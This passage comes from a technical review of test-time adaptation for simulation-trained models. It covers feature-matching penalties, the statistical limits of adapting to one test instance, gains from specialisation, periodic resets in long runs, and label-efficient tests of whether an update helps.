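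Their remedy is to keep the test features similar to the training features. After training, a program stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training features. At test time, the loss includes a penalty

‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖Σ − Σ′‖²,

where μ′ and Σ′ are the mean and covariance of the test features. With this penalty, accuracy in the severe case rose from 50% to 93%.

They also tested the method on VisDA-C, where a network trained on rendered objects must classify photographs. The substitute task here was contrastive learning, which trains the network to give two altered copies of one image more similar features than copies of different images. The table shows the percentage of photographs each method misclassified, averaged over the 12 classes and for cars alone.

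| Method | Average error | Error on cars |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 58.7 | 30.6 |
| Tent | 42.7 | 48.2 |
| Feature penalty only | 39.6 | 64.8 |
| Contrastive task only | 25.7 | 37.0 |
| Both | 22.5 | 31.7 |

The combined method more than halved the average error on a real sim-to-real problem. It reduced the error on every class except cars, and the penalty alone doubled the error on cars. The frozen network's score on cars may be misleading, though. It got over 99% of trucks wrong, so it may have labeled many vehicles as cars.

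The feature penalty also relies on each class being as common in reality as in the simulation. Niu and colleagues call a change in these proportions label shift and note that it arises naturally in medical screening and fraud detection. If half the simulated vehicles are buses but only 5% of the real ones are, matching the average features will make some real cars look like buses to the model.

### How much the test instance can reveal

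Even a perfectly chosen training task can't help if the test instance contains too little information. Suppose one setting of a simulator, such as the average moisture of a field, is wrong by d. The test instance contains n independent measurements of the right value, each with variance s². A static model keeps the old setting and has a squared error of d². A model that adopts the average of the measurements has an expected squared error of s²/n. Adapting is therefore better when

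d² > s²/n.

With d = 0.5 and s = 1, this requires more than 4 measurements.

The model can also move only part of the way. If it moves a fraction α from the old setting towards the new estimate, its expected squared error is

(1 − α)²d² + α²s²/n,

which is lowest at α = d²/(d² + s²/n). Now add an error b that no setting removes, perhaps because the simulator has the wrong kind of equation. This adds b² to the squared error of every model. The table uses b = 0.5:

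| Measurements | Static | Fully adapted | Best partial move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A small move helps even with a single measurement, which is a good reason to start from trained weights and take small steps. However, the best α depends on d, which is unknown. No amount of data brings the error below 0.25, because adaptation is limited to the settings that the simulator has.

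An effect missing from the simulator can also distort the estimate. If a faulty probe adds 0.6 to every reading, the average settles 0.6 away from the truth. Full adaptation then raises the squared setting error from 0.25 to 0.36, however many readings there are. Sequential estimation with a misspecified scientific simulator can go wrong in the same way.

Liu and colleagues tested how sample size affects a classifier's error on foggy photographs from 100 classes. The error was 40.3% when they estimated the mean and covariance of the features from 64 images at a time, 37.0% with 256 images, and 36.0% with a running collection of 1,024. As in the toy calculation, each additional image helped less.

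The calculation counts only independent measurements. A hundred video frames of one parked car give little more information about a city's traffic than a single frame. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats dependence over time as a basic limit on what adaptation can achieve, along with the distribution shift itself and imperfect substitute training signals.

### Why specialising can help without a shift

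In the toy calculation, adapting only adds noise if d is zero. Yet the maze-playing agents improved by training on new mazes from a familiar generator. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) attributes such gains to the model's limited size. Even a large network has to represent many more concepts than it has feature dimensions, so concepts share dimensions and interfere with each other. The weights that work best on average are then a compromise for any particular input. So d may average zero over all inputs and still be substantial for each one.

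Hübotter and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs, which CLIP had converted into lists of 512 numbers. A separate network translated each list into 4,096 possible concepts, with only 16 active at a time, then converted the result back into 512 numbers. On these slightly simplified lists, one linear classifier trained on the whole training set had an accuracy of 71.3%. For each test image, they then trained a new classifier on just the 50 most similar training images and their labels. Accuracy rose to 72.6%, although the new classifiers had no additional training data.

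The 50 neighbours of a test image together involved about 180 concepts, but a classifier that used only about 40 of them did just as well. This supports the idea that few concepts matter for any one image. The advantage of specialising shrank as the models grew, in both image classification and language modelling, so specialising should matter most for models that would still benefit from being larger.

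This kind of test-time training can't correct a simulator's mistakes. If a model has trained only on simulated fields, the labelled examples closest to a real field are simulated too. If plants never drown in the simulator, none of the nearest 50 examples will include drowned plants.

An older experiment by Sun and colleagues also suggests that specialising helps. They compared online test-time training with a method that trained in advance on the original training data and the whole unlabelled test set. The online version did better on 13 of 15 corruptions, even though it had seen fewer test images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the online network being able to forget what it knew about clean photographs, while the other method had to find features that suited both clean and corrupted ones.

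Forgetting is costly if the operator still needs the old skills, as the World-Gymnast policy's losses on other tasks showed.

### Long runs and periodic resets

Small errors can accumulate when each update starts from the previous one. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) found that Tent's performance on blurred photographs began to decline after 10,000 to 20,000 images. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test, with 7.5 million images per run. The corruption changes gradually, for example from fog to noise, but the images stay equally hard for a frozen network.

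They compared existing methods with a deliberately simple one, RDumb, which returns the network to its original weights after every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Between resets it uses ETA, a version of Tent that skips uncertain predictions and those similar to earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The table shows average accuracy in percent on an older test and on the medium level of the new one:

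| Method | 750,000 images | 7.5 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| New normalisation statistics, no training | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 7.7 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA had the second-best score on the older test but the worst on the longer one, so a method can look stable for hundreds of thousands of images and still fail later. EATA avoided collapse with this network, but with a vision transformer, a newer design, it scored 38.5%, while the frozen version scored 42.0% and RDumb scored 50.2%.

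Resetting works because ETA learns fast and deteriorates slowly. It reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, so a reset network soon catches up. The exact interval matters little within a broad range. In a tuning experiment, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with one every 125. Resetting isn't always best. At the hardest level of the long test, EATA beat RDumb on four of nine network designs. On one of those four, RDumb's accuracy was 8.0%, below the frozen network's 9.3%.

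Apart from the one that only recomputes statistics, all of these methods train on the network's own predictions, so a mistake at one step can become the label for the next. MADNet, the stereo network, instead checks its predictions against images from a second camera, and adapting still helped over the whole KITTI drive. Long runs are evidently safer when the training signal comes from outside the network.

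Newer work tries to time the resets better. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the network when its predictions show signs of drift. Over nine runs of a million images each, this was 2 to 3 points more accurate than resetting at fixed intervals. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, which is a problem for any system that has to work all the time. It reports similar overall accuracy with a method that has no reset interval to tune.

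### Choosing settings without labels

A developer still has to decide how large the steps should be, how many to take and which weights to change. The substitute loss can't be used to make these choices, because gradient descent reduces it whether or not the main task benefits. In the example with two features, suppose the substitute task's right answer is 0. A step of size 1 then reduces the substitute loss to 0 but increases the error on the main task from 1 to 2.

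Other internal signals may come too late. Press and colleagues found that the weights keep growing during entropy minimisation, but the growth became explosive only after accuracy had collapsed.

The substitute loss is more useful before the update than after it, because a high initial loss can show which images need an update but not whether the update worked. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of test images had a loss below a chosen threshold. Updating on only the other 20% gave nearly the same accuracy as updating on every image, because that 20% included most of the wrong predictions.

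*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten methods and found that their settings were exceedingly difficult to choose when updates carry over between batches. Each update changes the starting point for the next, so the step size that looks best on the first batch may give poor results on the hundredth. The benefit also varied greatly with the quality of the starting model. When Press and colleagues relaxed EATA's cutoff for uncertain predictions from 0.4 to 0.7 of the maximum entropy, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while RDumb didn't collapse. In TTT-SCL, the seed graph and the penalty per arrow have similarly large effects, and there is no direct way to check either choice on a new table.

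One solution is to choose the settings using other data. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) recommends tuning on a separate set of corruptions and keeping the same settings for every later test. A team with a simulator could similarly leave some configurations out of training, adapt the model to data from them, and measure the results against the known labels. This would show whether the method works on unfamiliar configurations, but not whether it can handle what the simulator leaves out.

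Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tried several ways of choosing settings without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only strategies that worked consistently used either a few labelled test images or the pretraining data. Only one adaptation method, which resets the model at every step, did well regardless of how they chose its settings. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation*, a program picks a few images for a person to label, then uses those labels to choose the settings.

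### Testing an update on a few labelled cases

Real-world labels are expensive, so it matters how many a convincing test requires. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to use fewer. The method tests whether adding simulated data to a real training set improves a model, but the same calculation can compare a model before and after a test-time update.

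For each labelled real case, let δ be the old model's loss minus the new model's. Suppose the update makes no difference on average, and a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. Flipping the sign of any δ then gives an equally likely result. If the δ values for five cases are 3, 2, 4, 1 and 2, only one of the 32 possible combinations of signs gives an average that high. A result this good would therefore occur by chance about 3% of the time.

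aeSFT collects labelled cases in batches and turns the results of random sign flips into a running score. If the change is useless, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 10, or collect more cases if it hasn't, without fixing the sample size in advance.

In a task that involved scheduling network traffic, aeSFT identified 72% of the useful simulated datasets after an average of 32 labelled episodes. A more direct test of the average loss needed 144 to identify the same share. Both kept false alarms below the 10% target. However, even the "real" data in all three of Tao and colleagues' experiments came from programs, so the results don't show whether the method works on physical measurements.

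The faster test also assumes that the simulated data can't make the model worse on average. Test-time training can make it worse, and its failures may be rare but severe. Suppose an update reduces the loss by 1 in 19 cases out of 20 and increases it by 30 in the other. The average loss rises by 0.55, but there is a 77% chance that a random sample of five cases contains only improvements, and the sign-flip calculation then counts strongly in favour of the update. The direct test is safer here, although it needs more labels and a known upper limit on the loss.

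In causal discovery, even five labelled cases may be hard to find. Each case is a whole table with a known causal graph, so the 853 protein measurements in the Sachs dataset count as one case.
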